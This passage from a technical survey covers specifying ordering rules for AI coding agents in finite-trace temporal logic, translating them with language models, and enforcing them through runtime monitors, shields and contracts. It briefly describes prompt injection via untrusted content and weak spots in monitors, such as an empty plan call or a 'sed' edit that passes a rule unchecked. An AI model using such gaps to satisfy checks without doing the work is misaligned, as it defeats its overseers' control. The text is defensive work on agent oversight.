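The simpler-looking formula `G(edit → F test)` normally agrees with this rule on a session that ends with a final message. They differ when the harness cuts the agent off at its step limit. `finish` then never becomes true, so a session with untested edits satisfies the condition on finishing but violates `G(edit → F test)`. The condition on `finish` applies to the agent's decision to stop, whereas `G(edit → F test)` applies to the state in which the run left the code. The condition on `finish` is better suited to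 enforcement because a violation happens at an identifiable step, which a shield can refuse.

Both formulas accept a shell command that changes a file and runs the tests, which may be too lenient. `edit` and `test` are then true at the same step. `¬edit S test` holds at that step because no edit comes after it, and `F test` holds because "eventually" includes the present. Neither formula distinguishes running the tests before the change from running them after it. If that matters, whoever writes the rule needs separate propositions for the two cases, or a rule against combining edits and tests in one command.

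### A fresh plan for each task

Users often give an agent several tasks in one session. `O plan` stays true forever once the agent has planned, so a plan for the date parser would also permit edits for an unrelated task an hour later. The solution is to let the plan expire, as a test pass does:

`G(edit → (¬new_task S plan))`

Here `new_task` is true at the first step after a new request from the user. If that step is a plan, the formula accepts it, because the `since` operator restricts only the steps after the plan. If that step is an edit, it violates the formula, even if there were plans before it.

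The agent's own action might instead use up the plan. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of buying a new ticket before every bus ride. Adapted to a rule of one plan per commit, their formula becomes `G(commit → Y(¬commit S plan))`. The operator `Y` is necessary because the current step is a commit, so `¬commit` is false there. `Y` evaluates `¬commit S plan` at the previous step, where it holds only if the agent has planned since the previous commit.

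When a rule is translated into a formula, it is easy to leave out when a confirmation expires. Xiao and colleagues list a rule against prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source is written to steer the agent. The rule requires the agent to get a new confirmation after reading untrusted content and before sending anything. Their formula forbids sending until a confirmation has occurred, but leaves out the untrusted content. A confirmation at the start of the session would therefore satisfy it permanently, even if the agent read a malicious page afterwards. A formula with the since operator, in which each untrusted read cancels the earlier confirmation, would match the description.

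### Precedence, response and other known patterns

Most of these rules follow patterns named in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999), which collected requirements that recur across many systems to make formal checking accessible to ordinary developers. The planning and reading rules are precedence patterns, in which one event may happen only after another. `G(edit → F test)` is a response pattern, in which one event obliges another to follow. Each pattern also has a scope, such as the whole run or the part after a given event. The commit rule is a precedence pattern that restarts after every edit.

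DECLARE, the business-process framework from which AgentLTL descends, offers similar patterns as templates, including precedence and response. Its "alternate precedence" template requires the first action to happen again before each repeat of the second, just as every bus ride needs a new ticket. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) describes such rules as limiting which runs are legal and otherwise leaving the people doing the work free to vary them. This suits coding agents well because the four rules don't prescribe how many files to read or when to search, so an agent can adapt to the bug it is fixing.

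Choosing a template and filling in two event names is easier than composing a formula, and it avoids some of the mistakes above. But the commit rule involves three events, so a two-event template can't express it.

### What LTLf cannot require

De Giacomo and Vardi recall that LTLf can express exactly what first-order logic can express about a finite sequence, that is, statements about whether steps with certain properties exist and which come earlier. Star-free regular expressions, which may use complement ("everything except") but not unrestricted repetition, can express the same properties.

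It follows that no LTLf formula can require an even number of edits. A given formula can keep track of only so much. Once a session is nothing but a long enough run of edits, the formula can no longer distinguish n edits from n + 1. Linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) removes this limit by allowing regular expressions inside formulas. An even number of edits becomes:

`⟨((¬edit)*; edit; (¬edit)*; edit)*; (¬edit)*⟩ end`

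The star means any number of repetitions, the semicolon means "followed by", and `end` marks the end of the trace. The expression groups the edits into pairs, with any other steps around them. Deciding satisfiability is no harder in the worst case for LDLf than for LTLf.

LTLf cannot require an even number of edits, but this limit matters less for coding rules than the ones below because few users will ever want such a rule. LTLf can express the more practical kinds of counting. For example, the formula `¬F(commit ∧ X F(commit ∧ X F commit))` allows at most two commits. LTLf can also require edits and tests to alternate strictly, provided that no step can be both.

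**Data.** A formula has a fixed, finite set of propositions, but an agent can name any number of files, branches and commands. There are several ways around this:

- Elkoussy and Perez add quantifiers. Their software collects the values that appear in the trace, such as file names, substitutes each one into the formula and checks the results separately. If the trace contains no files, a rule about every file is automatically satisfied.
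- Xiao and colleagues keep running totals outside the formula. At most two transfers is simply `G(count(transfer) ≤ 2)`. The monitor updates the count and passes on only whether the comparison is true, so the formula stays the same size whatever the limit.
- Anand and colleagues check arguments with a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. In their example, a booking may be in business class only if the traveller has given an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Because the solver can search for permitted values as well as test a proposed one, it can repair the call by changing the class to economy.

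The same approach could restrict a coding agent's `git push` to branches that the agent had created earlier in the session.

**Permission.** LTLf describes what happens in a run, and De Giacomo and Vardi point out that it cannot express that an action is possible. A user can forbid edits without a plan but can't require that edits be allowed after one. A shield that blocked every tool call would satisfy all four rules, as would an agent that did nothing. Satisfying the rules therefore doesn't show that the agent can still get its work done.

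Each formula applies to the trace of a single run, but some requirements, called hyperproperties, compare two or more runs. An example is that the agent must make the same edits whether or not a file contains a hidden instruction. Elkoussy and Perez note that their language can't express hyperproperties even with quantifiers, and give the example that parallel tool calls must not interfere with each other.

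A formula over tool names cannot check whether a plan is good. If `plan` means that the agent has called `update_plan`, then calling it with an empty plan makes `plan` true. AgentLTL lets users define their own predicates, so someone could add `good_plan` and have a program or a language model evaluate it, but the formula would then be only as reliable as that evaluation. A formula also does not show that the order it specifies is worth following. Elkoussy and Perez warn that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe.

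### Formula or script

The developers of the Linux kernel have had to choose a notation for a similar job. The kernel can check its own behaviour as it runs, and at first developers had to write the rules as automata, which list every state of a process and every transition between states. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Linear temporal logic*, the automata for some complex rules proved "complicated, hard to understand, and error-prone". The developers therefore added temporal logic as an alternative. Their notation uses words instead of symbols, because readers may not know the logic, and makes parentheses compulsory to avoid ambiguity. In this notation the planning rule would be:

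`RULE = ((not EDIT) until PLAN) or (always (not EDIT))`

A tool then generates C code from the line. This is testimony from practice, not a measured comparison, and it concerns complex rules.

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes a similar case for agents, drawing on hardware testing, where hand-written counters and state machines are "often delicate and prone to errors". It adds that a complete state machine often specifies too much. In its demonstration, three cooperating agents handle weather questions, greetings and farewells respectively. The full diagram has five states, while the checks are three short expressions that do not constrain the rest of the behaviour. One of them requires that a handover to the greeting agent lead to a greeting and then straight back to the weather agent.

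For the four coding rules, though, a script is not much harder to write, since a few flags and a set of file names would be enough. Mistakes are more likely in details such as a flag's initial value. The commit and finishing rules can each use a flag that records whether the latest edits have been tested. The commit flag must start as "not tested", because a commit always needs a pass, while the finishing flag must start as "tested", because a session without edits may end freely. The formulas express this difference with a strong since for the commit rule and a weak since for the finishing rule. In a script, the only difference is the initial value, which a reviewer could easily overlook.

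Formulas become more useful as rules accumulate. The same formula can block calls during a run and score the trace afterwards, so both checks apply the same rule. A program can also search a set of formulas for contradictions, as Xiao and colleagues do with their rule library. For example, one rules file might require a plan as the very first call, while another requires the agent to read the contribution guide first. If each rule were written as a separate script, both scripts would look correct, but the agent couldn't make any first call without breaking a rule. A solver can detect this conflict before any session starts if the formulas also specify that one call can't be both a plan and a read.

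Scripts are still better than formulas when most of the difficulty is in processing the data. Fan and colleagues' harness detects outside changes by comparing file hashes, and a formula would not simplify that comparison. Even with a formula, someone has to write the code that decides whether a shell command counts as an edit or whether test output counts as a pass.

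## From a written instruction to a correct formula

Someone who writes "always plan before you edit" in a rules file has probably not considered every case the sentence might apply to. Before a program can enforce the rule, a person or a language model has to decide how the rule applies in those cases and then write a formula that expresses those decisions. Mistakes are common in both steps.

### What the instruction leaves open

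The sentence leaves at least four questions unanswered:

- Does one plan cover the whole session, or does each task need its own? `G(edit → O plan)` expresses the looser reading and `G(edit → (¬new_task S plan))` the stricter one. A very literal reader of "always" might even want a new plan for every edit, which the `parse_date` session would have violated at call 6.
- Does a scratch file count? An agent may write a throwaway script to reproduce a bug before it knows enough to plan. To allow this, `edit` must be true only for changes to the project's own files.
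- Does a changed plan need approval? If a person must approve each version, the rule becomes `G(edit → (¬plan_changed S approved))`. But if the agent also calls `update_plan` to tick off finished steps, `plan_changed` has to ignore the ticks, or the user must approve the plan again after each one.
- Does a failed planning call count?

A short trace shows how much the answers matter:

| Step | Call | Result |
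|---|---|---|
| 1 | `update_plan` with a malformed list of steps | error, no plan stored |
| 2 | `write_file` on `scratch/leap.py` | file created |
| 3 | `update_plan`: fix the leap-year check, run the tests | plan stored |
| 4 | `edit_file` on `src/dates.py` | a diff of the change |

Let `plan` be true for every `update_plan` call, and `plan_ok` only for those that store a plan. If the scratch file counts as an edit, `G(edit → O plan)` accepts this trace because step 1 makes `plan` true, but `G(edit → O plan_ok)` rejects it at step 2. If it doesn't, both formulas accept the trace. Both formulas are defensible translations of the sentence, and only the user can say which one is right.

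Anand and colleagues face the same question in their MENTOR shield. They define a separate proposition for a successful booking, so a failed attempt does not fulfil the duty to book. Their rule requiring a distance check before booking uses a proposition that is true for any distance-check call, so a failed check would apparently satisfy it.

### How often people get the formula wrong

People also make mistakes when the meaning is clear. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) reports four rounds of surveys on this. The first round, with 90 students on a logic course, produced the questions. The later rounds tested 57 students, 29 researchers who mostly worked in formal methods, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated sentences about simple devices, such as a panel of coloured lights, into temporal logic. Each student group got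 47% of the formulas wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier, with error rates between 15% and 24%.

The most common mistake was leaving out an "always" (`G`), which would almost disable the monitor for a coding rule. Without `G`, the commit rule is `commit → (¬edit S tests_pass)`. It applies only to the first step, so every session that doesn't start with a commit satisfies it.

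Another frequent answer was `G(Red) U (not Red)`. This formula is satisfiable, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. It is true whenever the red light is off at the first step, because "until" then holds regardless of its left side. A check for unsatisfiable formulas would therefore miss this mistake.

*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, later reported surveys that covered LTLf. Students on a course that taught LTLf wrote 21% of their formulas incorrectly in one year and 25% in the next. At a research symposium on finite-trace logics, the figure was 34%. The researchers there answered a random subset of the questions and had received no lecture beforehand, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were worse than the students. All three groups made far fewer errors (2%, 3% and 8%) when they only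 had to decide whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Both studies concentrated on the operators that look forward, so they give no error rate for "since".

Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, compared LTL with easier notations. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students to write rules in LTL, in the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues, or in a query language for streams of events. The five tasks came from lending, hospitals and construction, and several concerned order, such as handing out a pamphlet about lead paint before starting a renovation. Three experts graded every answer. These are the average scores for capturing the intended meaning:

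| Participants | LTL | Patterns | Event queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's course | 28.5% | 50.2% | 38.2% |
| Master's course | 30.9% | 46.9% | 49.7% |
| At least one year in industry (from both courses) | 30.5% | 48.6% | 44.5% |

The students had a week to prepare from written material and worked on paper, so the low scores are partly due to a lack of practice. The patterns helped considerably, but the average answer written with them still earned about half the marks.

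Experts can also mistranslate instructions. Czepa and colleagues give `¬activity_2 U activity_1` as a correct translation of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened", but this formula uses the strong until where the weak until is needed.

### Letting a model write the formula

A language model can write the formula instead, though it tends to make more mistakes on complex formulas. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and judged all 450 resulting formulas by hand. They conclude that such models are becoming useful assistants for this work, even without special training. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026), models succeeded less often on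 larger formulas and those with more deeply nested temporal operators. The length of the English text had a less consistent effect, so a short instruction may still be hard to translate.

Accuracy figures also depend on how graders treat ambiguity. Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that fitted the requirement. According to *LTLGuard* (2026), an earlier evaluation of the tool nl2spec counted a formula as correct only if it matched the expert's reading.

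Language models used to be particularly weak at writing formulas about the past. In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled tested GPT-3.5 on 30 sentences. It translated 10% correctly when the prompt only described the operators, and 30% after training on 570 examples. Even GPT-4 defined some of the operators wrongly, which Cohen and Peled attribute to how little has been written about this variant of temporal logic. Current models are much stronger, but these results are a reason to define "since" and "once" in the prompt.

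MENTOR has several models check one another's work. Its translation loop runs once for each manual, before any agent starts work:

1. A translator model reads the manual and the tool descriptions and writes the rules.
2. An evaluator model writes test traces, including the results of the calls, and labels each one as compliant or non-compliant with the manual.
3. An ordinary program applies the rules to the traces and lists every case where the verdict differs from the label.
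4. The translator revises the rule or contests the label by citing the manual, and the evaluator reviews the objection.
5. An orchestrator model coordinates the revisions and settles any remaining disagreements by consulting the manual.

The loop ends when the rules and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds. Suppose the evaluator wrote the four-step trace above and labelled it non-compliant because the agent created a file before any plan existed. The program would report that `G(edit → O plan)` accepts the trace. The translator could then switch to `plan_ok`, or object that creating a scratch file is not an edit. If the manual doesn't mention scratch files, the models can only guess and may agree on a reading that the user doesn't share. If the evaluator never writes such a trace, the question doesn't come up. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is some evidence of consistency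 but does not prove that the rules capture every requirement.

They also tested how much the choice of model matters. Different models wrote the rules, and shielded agents then attempted company procedures ("Operations") and retail customer service. The table shows the chance that three runs of the same task all succeed:

| Task domain and agent | Rules by Claude Opus 5 | Rules by Claude Sonnet | Rules by GPT-5.5 |
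|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, Llama 3.1 | 38% | 9% | 47% |
| Operations, Qwen3 | 64% | 34% | 68% |
| Operations, Gemma 4 | 75% | 68% | 79% |
| Retail, Llama 3.1 | 28% | 25% | 9% |
| Retail, Qwen3 | 39% | 46% | 39% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 | 33% | 32% | 35% |

Anand and colleagues conclude that the loop needs strong models. The Operations results support this, since Sonnet's rules did far worse with two of the three agents. The retail results are mixed, and most of the differences could be due to chance because the standard errors are about 4 to 7 points. The scores also measure the whole shield, so a wrong formula affects them only if some task depends on it.

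It is less clear how much the loop itself contributes. Anand and colleagues also used the loop to write rules in AgentSpec, another rule language for agents. But a simpler method, giving a model four or five test cases as examples, produced AgentSpec rules that worked about as well.

The loop can catch an error only if one of its test traces exposes it. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for compliance with written procedures, uses a more systematic search. A language model writes the checks for a task and, separately, a model of the procedure that specifies when each tool may run and what it changes. A constraint solver then searches all traces up to a fixed length for two kinds of mismatch. If a trace passes the checks but violates the procedure model, the checks may be too weak or the procedure model too strict. If a trace fits the procedure model but fails a single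 check, the checks may be too strict or the procedure model too weak. The system repairs these mismatches automatically and asks a person only as a last resort. It produced 285 tasks in six domains, some from manuals of more than 50 pages. But the checks and the procedure model come from the same text, so both can contain the same misreading.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, relied more on people. They translated a 1,242-word airline policy into constraints for a solver and tried four methods:

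- Asking a model for the constraints directly produced syntax errors and incomplete rules.
- Returning the solver's error messages to the model fixed the syntax, but the result still omitted many essential rules.
- A commercial reasoning tool from Amazon covered about 95% of the policy, according to a language model that judged it. Many of its rules were still too weak. One allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but did not forbid later ones.
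- The version they finally used added custom prompts and manual corrections to the commercial tool's output.

The cancellation error is easy to repeat in a coding rule. "You may edit once you have a plan" sounds like a condition that permits editing, but a formula that expresses only this permission does not forbid editing without a plan.

*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025), a guard for web agents, also starts from policy documents. GPT-4o extracts individual policies and turns them into temporal-logic rules. GPT-4o then alternates between splitting vague rules into concrete ones that a program can check and merging duplicates, partly because the splitting can introduce repeated or contradictory rules. Human experts may review the result. Because some rules may still be inaccurate, the guard gives each one a learned weight instead of treating it as absolute. This reduces false alarms,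 but the guard may allow an action that breaks a correct rule.

None of these systems translated rules for a coding agent. A rules file with four ordering rules is much shorter than an airline policy, so its author can reasonably review every formula by hand.

### Checking a finished rule set

Some mistakes in a formula can be detected without knowing its intended meaning. The simplest check is for satisfiability, which means that at least one trace satisfies the formula. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the formula is correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a translation system whose output was well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial in 86.2% of cases, but only 27.8% of its formulas were equivalent to the intended ones.

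Satisfiability is more useful for finding conflicts between rules. Suppose a rules file contains the commit rule and also says "run the tests only on committed code":

- `G(commit → (¬edit S tests_pass))`
- `G(test → (¬edit S commit))`

If no single call can both test and commit, the two rules together require a test run before the first commit and a commit before the first test run, so the agent can do neither. A plain satisfiability check still passes, because a session with no tests and no commits satisfies both rules. The check finds the conflict only if it also requires something the agent must be able to do, such as `F commit`. It is worth running one such check for each ordinary activity, including editing a file and then finishing.

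A rule can also hold only because its trigger never occurs, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, `G(edit → O plan)` is true of every session in which `edit` is never true. That is harmless if the agent changed nothing. But if `edit` only recognizes `edit_file` and the agent changes files with `sed`, the rule passes without checking those changes. MENTOR's rule language has a similar risk. It tracks each route or file separately, and if it can't extract a name from a call, it assigns the call to none of them, so a misspelled field name could keep a rule about files from ever applying. To detect such problems, the rule's author can count how often each trigger occurs in recorded sessions. A planning rule whose trigger never occurs in a hundred bug fixes is almost certainly broken.

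The rule's author can also replay the same recordings through the monitor without blocking anything, then read the violations and decide whether the agent or the formula was wrong. If the rule rejects many sessions that the user was happy with, it is probably mistranslated or stricter than the user wants. Replay can also reveal that a rule is too weak, but only if the recordings include behaviour the rule should forbid, so it helps to add a few invented bad sessions.

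When two formulas seem plausible, a solver can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, like the four-step trace above. The user can then say whether that trace should be allowed. This seems more reliable than asking the user to approve a formula, because the survey participants were much better at judging traces than at writing formulas. Judging a trace against one's own intention is somewhat different from the survey task, but it requires no knowledge of logic.

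Traces used to correct the rules are no longer an independent test of them. Winston and colleagues found some of their weak rules by running the same benchmark they used to evaluate the finished system, so their results may be somewhat optimistic. A rule author with enough recorded sessions can avoid this by setting some aside until the rules are final.

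## Checking a rule while the agent runs

A monitor has to evaluate each rule before every call, while the trace is still incomplete. Elkoussy and Perez evaluate the whole trace so far each time. A monitor can avoid this by keeping a short summary of the past, called its state, and updating it at each step. Three states are enough for the planning rule, `G(edit → O plan)`:

| State | After a plan | After an edit | After any other call |
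|---|---|---|---|
| No plan yet | Plan made | Violation | No plan yet |
| Plan made | Plan made | Plan made | Plan made |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

A machine like this, with finitely many states and exactly one next state for every input, is a deterministic finite automaton. The next table runs it on four calls, first as a monitor that only watches and then as part of a shield:

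| Proposed call | State when only watching | State with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | No plan yet | No plan yet |
| `edit_file` | Violation | No plan yet (call blocked) |
| `update_plan` | Violation | Plan made |
| `edit_file` | Violation | Plan made |

If the monitor only records calls, a plan made after the first edit comes too late, because the edit is already in the trace. The shield looks up the next state before the call runs. It blocks the first edit because that edit would lead to "violation", so the agent can still plan and then edit.

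### When the monitor may change state

A blocked call never ran, so it must not change the monitor's state. If the monitor moved to "violation", it could never leave that state, and the shield would block every later call, including the one that would supply the missing plan. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove rejected calls from the trace that ContrAgent monitors.

When one rule blocks a call, the monitors for all the other rules must ignore that call too. Suppose the tests have passed and the agent then tries to edit a file it hasn't read. The reading rule blocks the edit. If the commit rule's monitor still recorded an edit, it would discard the test pass, and the agent would have to rerun the tests on unchanged code. The same problem arises if a user refuses permission for a call that the shield has allowed. The safest approach is therefore to check a call before it runs but save the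 monitors' new states only after it has run.

A monitor can't check facts about results, such as `tests_pass`, until the tool returns. ContrAgent therefore evaluates each step in two stages, checking propositions about the request before the call and those about the result afterwards. It can then withhold a result from the model, but withholding it does not undo what the tool did.

The combined command `pytest && git commit -am "Fix"` commits only if the tests pass, so it serves the purpose of the commit rule. But the monitor must allow or block it before either part runs. Unless an earlier test pass is still valid, a cautious shield will block the command, and the agent must send the two parts as separate calls.

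### Compiling the formula or rewriting it

Software can generate an automaton from any LTLf formula. In *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) first build a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states. Each state is a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace must satisfy, so a formula with n subformulas can produce up to 2^n states. A deterministic automaton must track every set that is still possible, so it may need up to 2^(2^n) states. *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023) proves that double-exponential growth is unavoidable for a related kind of automaton that checks the prefixes of a run.

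Rules about the past take less computation to check because the monitor doesn't have to keep track of possible futures. For each subformula, it stores whether the subformula was true at the previous step. It computes the new values from these and the current call, which is how the "since" column of the commit example was filled in from the top. This takes n yes-or-no values, which have at most 2^n combinations. *Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) likewise gives single-exponential time to build the automaton for a past-time formula and double-exponential time for LTLf. A monitor can store the n values without ever listing the combinations. Putting `G` in front of a condition on the past adds only one more value, which records whether the condition has ever failed. All four coding rules can be written in this form.

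The worst case is rarely a problem for short rules. According to *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019), the smallest deterministic automata for LTLf formulas tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the nondeterministic ones that existing tools build. The commit rule needs only three states: no valid test pass, a valid test pass, and violation. The reading rule needs a small automaton for each file. These automata should stay separate, because a merged automaton for 200 files would have to track 2^200 combinations of read and unread files.

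The other standard construction, progression, uses the formula itself as the state. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use it in TRAC, a family of monitors for systems built on language models. Write φ′ for what remains of φ after the current step. The main rewriting rules are:

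- A proposition becomes True or False.
- `G φ` becomes `φ′ ∧ G φ`.
- `F φ` becomes `φ′ ∨ F φ`.
- `φ U ψ` becomes `ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ))`, and `W` works the same way.

In its forward form, the planning rule is `(¬edit) W plan`. A `read_file` call turns it into `False ∨ (True ∧ ((¬edit) W plan))`, which simplifies to the original formula. A plan turns it into True, and an edit without a plan turns it into False. These three formulas correspond exactly to the automaton's three states.

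After an untested edit, progression rewrites `G(edit → F test)` as `F test ∧ G(edit → F test)`. The added `F test` means that a test is still due, and the next test run removes it. Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression partly because a person can read the remaining formula and the monitor can add it to the model's prompt as a reminder. Users can also add or remove a rule during a session without rebuilding an automaton.

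Progression constructs only the formulas that a session reaches, but its worst case is no better, because there can still be 2^(2^n) different remainders and a single remainder can be exponentially long. The program also has to simplify each remainder, or every new edit would add another copy of `F test`.

Progression can report a violation late. For example, no run can satisfy `F test ∧ G ¬test`, but the formula isn't literally False, and a step without a test leaves it unchanged. The monitor would detect the contradiction only when a test occurred or the run ended. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such cases "seldom occur in real specifications". ContrAgent also uses progression, so its reports of a permanent violation are always correct but sometimes late.

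### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

A plain "satisfied" or "violated" isn't enough during a run, because later calls may change the answer. De Giacomo and colleagues define four verdicts, exactly one of which applies at any point:

- **Permanently satisfied:** the trace satisfies the rule, and so will every continuation.
- **Permanently violated:** the trace breaks the rule, and so will every continuation.
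- **Currently satisfied:** the trace satisfies the rule, but some continuation would break it.
- **Currently violated:** the trace breaks the rule, but some continuation would satisfy it.

One automaton can supply all four. For each state, a program works out whether a run that ended there would satisfy the rule and whether later steps could change that. Here are the verdicts for three rules in a session without a shield:

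| Call | `G(edit → O plan)` | `G(commit → (¬edit S tests_pass))` | `G(edit → F test)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | currently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `update_plan` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently satisfied |
| `edit_file` | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied | currently violated |
| `git commit` | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | currently violated |
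| `pytest`, all pass | permanently satisfied | permanently violated | currently satisfied |

The rule in the last column is never permanently violated before the run ends, because the agent could still run the tests. Every edit would then have a test at the same step or later, which satisfies the rule. The rule is never permanently satisfied either, because the agent could always make another edit and not test it.

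This argument assumes that the agent can still run a test. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, distinguish systems in which any sequence of actions is possible from those in which some sequences cannot occur. If the agent works in a container with no test runner and no way to install one, it can never meet the obligation, but a monitor built only from the formula will still report "currently violated".

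A set of rules can be permanently violated before any single rule in it is. In a ticket-booking example from De Giacomo and colleagues, a customer who pays must eventually get a ticket, and no customer may both get a ticket and cancel. Once a customer has paid and cancelled, the first rule requires a ticket and the second forbids it. Separate monitors report only that the first rule is currently violated and the second is currently satisfied. A monitor for the combined rules immediately reports a permanent violation, which helps a look-ahead shield avoid dead ends.

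TRAC's logic treats runs as infinite, so it uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet. These are enough to detect a permanent violation. But "neither yet" covers both rules that are currently satisfied and rules that are currently violated, so it doesn't show whether the agent could stop now without breaking a rule.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A rule is a safety rule if every violation becomes permanent at some identifiable step. The planning, reading and commit rules are all safety rules, but `G(edit → F test)` is not, because the agent can always run the test later.

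Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, showed that a monitor can enforce only safety rules if it sees just the steps of the current run and can only halt that run. The run may end after any action, so the monitor must forbid any action that would leave a rule violated, even if the next action would have repaired the violation. To enforce `G(edit → F test)`, it would have to forbid every edit that did not include a test in the same call.

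However, some safety rules are not enforceable. "The tests never fail after the first commit" is a safety rule, but a shield can detect a failure only after the tests have run. It could prevent the failure only by forbidding test runs.

Setting a deadline can turn an obligation into a safety rule. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety rule when it is changed to "nobody waits longer than a fixed time." For a coding agent, the rule might be that a test must run within ten calls of an edit. If nine calls have passed without a test, the shield blocks everything except a test. Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether a run may end during those ten calls without a test. If ending early counts as a violation, part of the obligation remains.

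Most coding harnesses can refuse a single call and let the agent continue, as well as halt a run. Ligatti and colleagues call this kind of refusal suppression. Their edit automata can also insert actions, and a monitor that can both suppress and insert can enforce some rules that aren't safety rules. For example, it could hold back a file edit until the agent asks for a test, then let both run.

Ligatti and colleagues require a good monitor to be sound and transparent. A sound monitor lets through only what obeys the rule, and a transparent one preserves the meaning of runs that already obey it. A monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent. Their strictest form of enforcement also requires the monitor to pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next. They think this is usually the right standard for interactive programs, where an action has to return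 a value before the program continues.

A coding agent needs the result of an edit before it chooses its next call, and the tests have to run on the edited file, so holding the edit back would disrupt its work. A harness could get a similar effect by letting the agent edit and test a separate copy of the repository, then copying the changes to the original after the test run.

Insertion suits the finishing rule well. That rule requires that the tests run, not that they pass, so the shield could run them itself when the agent tries to finish. It couldn't supply a missing plan as easily, because someone would have to write the plan.

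### Turning an obligation into a condition on finishing

The finishing rule avoids the open-ended obligation because it applies to the agent's final message. More generally, the monitor can allow `finish` only when no obligation is outstanding, which in terms of the four verdicts means that no rule is currently violated. The monitor can then check "a test must eventually follow" at one step, when the agent calls `finish`.

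Here the shield has to refuse the final message and let the agent continue. Halting the run would satisfy the rule, since `finish` would never happen, but it would leave the untested edits in place. The harness therefore needs a hook that can reject a stop, like the one in Gemini CLI. ContrAgent similarly sends the model a message about each outstanding obligation at the end of a session, and counts the obligation as a failure if the agent still doesn't act.

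The condition gives no protection if a step limit, a crash or the user ends the run early, because `finish` never occurs. The harness can still evaluate `G(edit → F test)` when the run ends, since "currently violated" then becomes final. If the formula is violated, the harness could run the tests itself or warn the user that the latest edits are untested. The ten-call deadline would also limit how long an edit could stay untested.

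The condition can also trap the agent. If the test runner is broken and a failed launch doesn't count as a test, the agent can neither satisfy the rule nor stop. It will probably keep trying until it reaches the step limit, so the rule needs an exception, such as letting the agent hand the problem to a person.

### Contracts that separate the agent from its environment

A broken test runner may not be the agent's fault, and a single formula doesn't show who was responsible. ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues presented in September 2026, addresses this with contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee the agent must keep while the assumption holds. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorized limit.

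During a run, a contract has one of three values:

- **IDLE:** the assumption is permanently violated, so the guarantee no longer binds the agent.
- **FAIL:** the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not.
- **ACTIVE:** neither of these has happened, though an obligation may still be outstanding.

For the finishing rule, the assumption could be that the test runner starts whenever the agent calls it. If the runner crashes, the contract becomes IDLE and the report gives the environment as the cause. But the agent may have caused the crash itself, for instance by breaking a configuration file. ContrAgent treats all tool results as facts about the environment, so this contract would excuse the agent from a rule that the agent itself had made impossible to follow. Assumptions like this need particular care in coding, because the agent's edits affect nearly every later result.

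Xiao and colleagues also prove when checks during a run agree with checks afterwards. When the finished trace satisfies the assumption and the guarantee is a safety rule, the contract ends as FAIL if and only if it was already FAIL at some point during the run. In these cases, a live monitor that computes the verdicts exactly catches every failure that a later check would catch. Progression may detect the failure later than an exact monitor would. The result does not cover obligations such as `G(edit → F test)`, which can fail at the end of the run without having failed before.

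The checks themselves take very little time. Xiao and colleagues measured them on a laptop, including the time to evaluate the propositions:

| Workload | Contracts | Median per call | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synthetic contract | 1 | 0.005 ms | 0.012 ms |
| SOPBench (customer-service procedures) | 38 to 65 | 0.097 ms | 0.272 ms |
| AgentDojo (attacks hidden in tool results) | 8 to 14 | 0.162 ms | 0.933 ms |
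| τ²-bench (customer-service conversations) | 43 | 0.592 ms | 1.380 ms |

AgentDojo takes longer to check than SOPBench despite having far fewer contracts, probably because its contracts search earlier tool results for matching text. None of these workloads is software development, where parsing shell commands or hashing files could make checks slower.

Enforcement adds more time than the checks themselves take. On SOPBench, the median task took 0.135 seconds longer with ContrAgent, presumably in part because the agent had to respond to blocked calls. Stating the procedure in the prompt added 0.905 seconds, and having a second language model judge each call added 1.34 seconds.

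### Judging and predicting with TRAC

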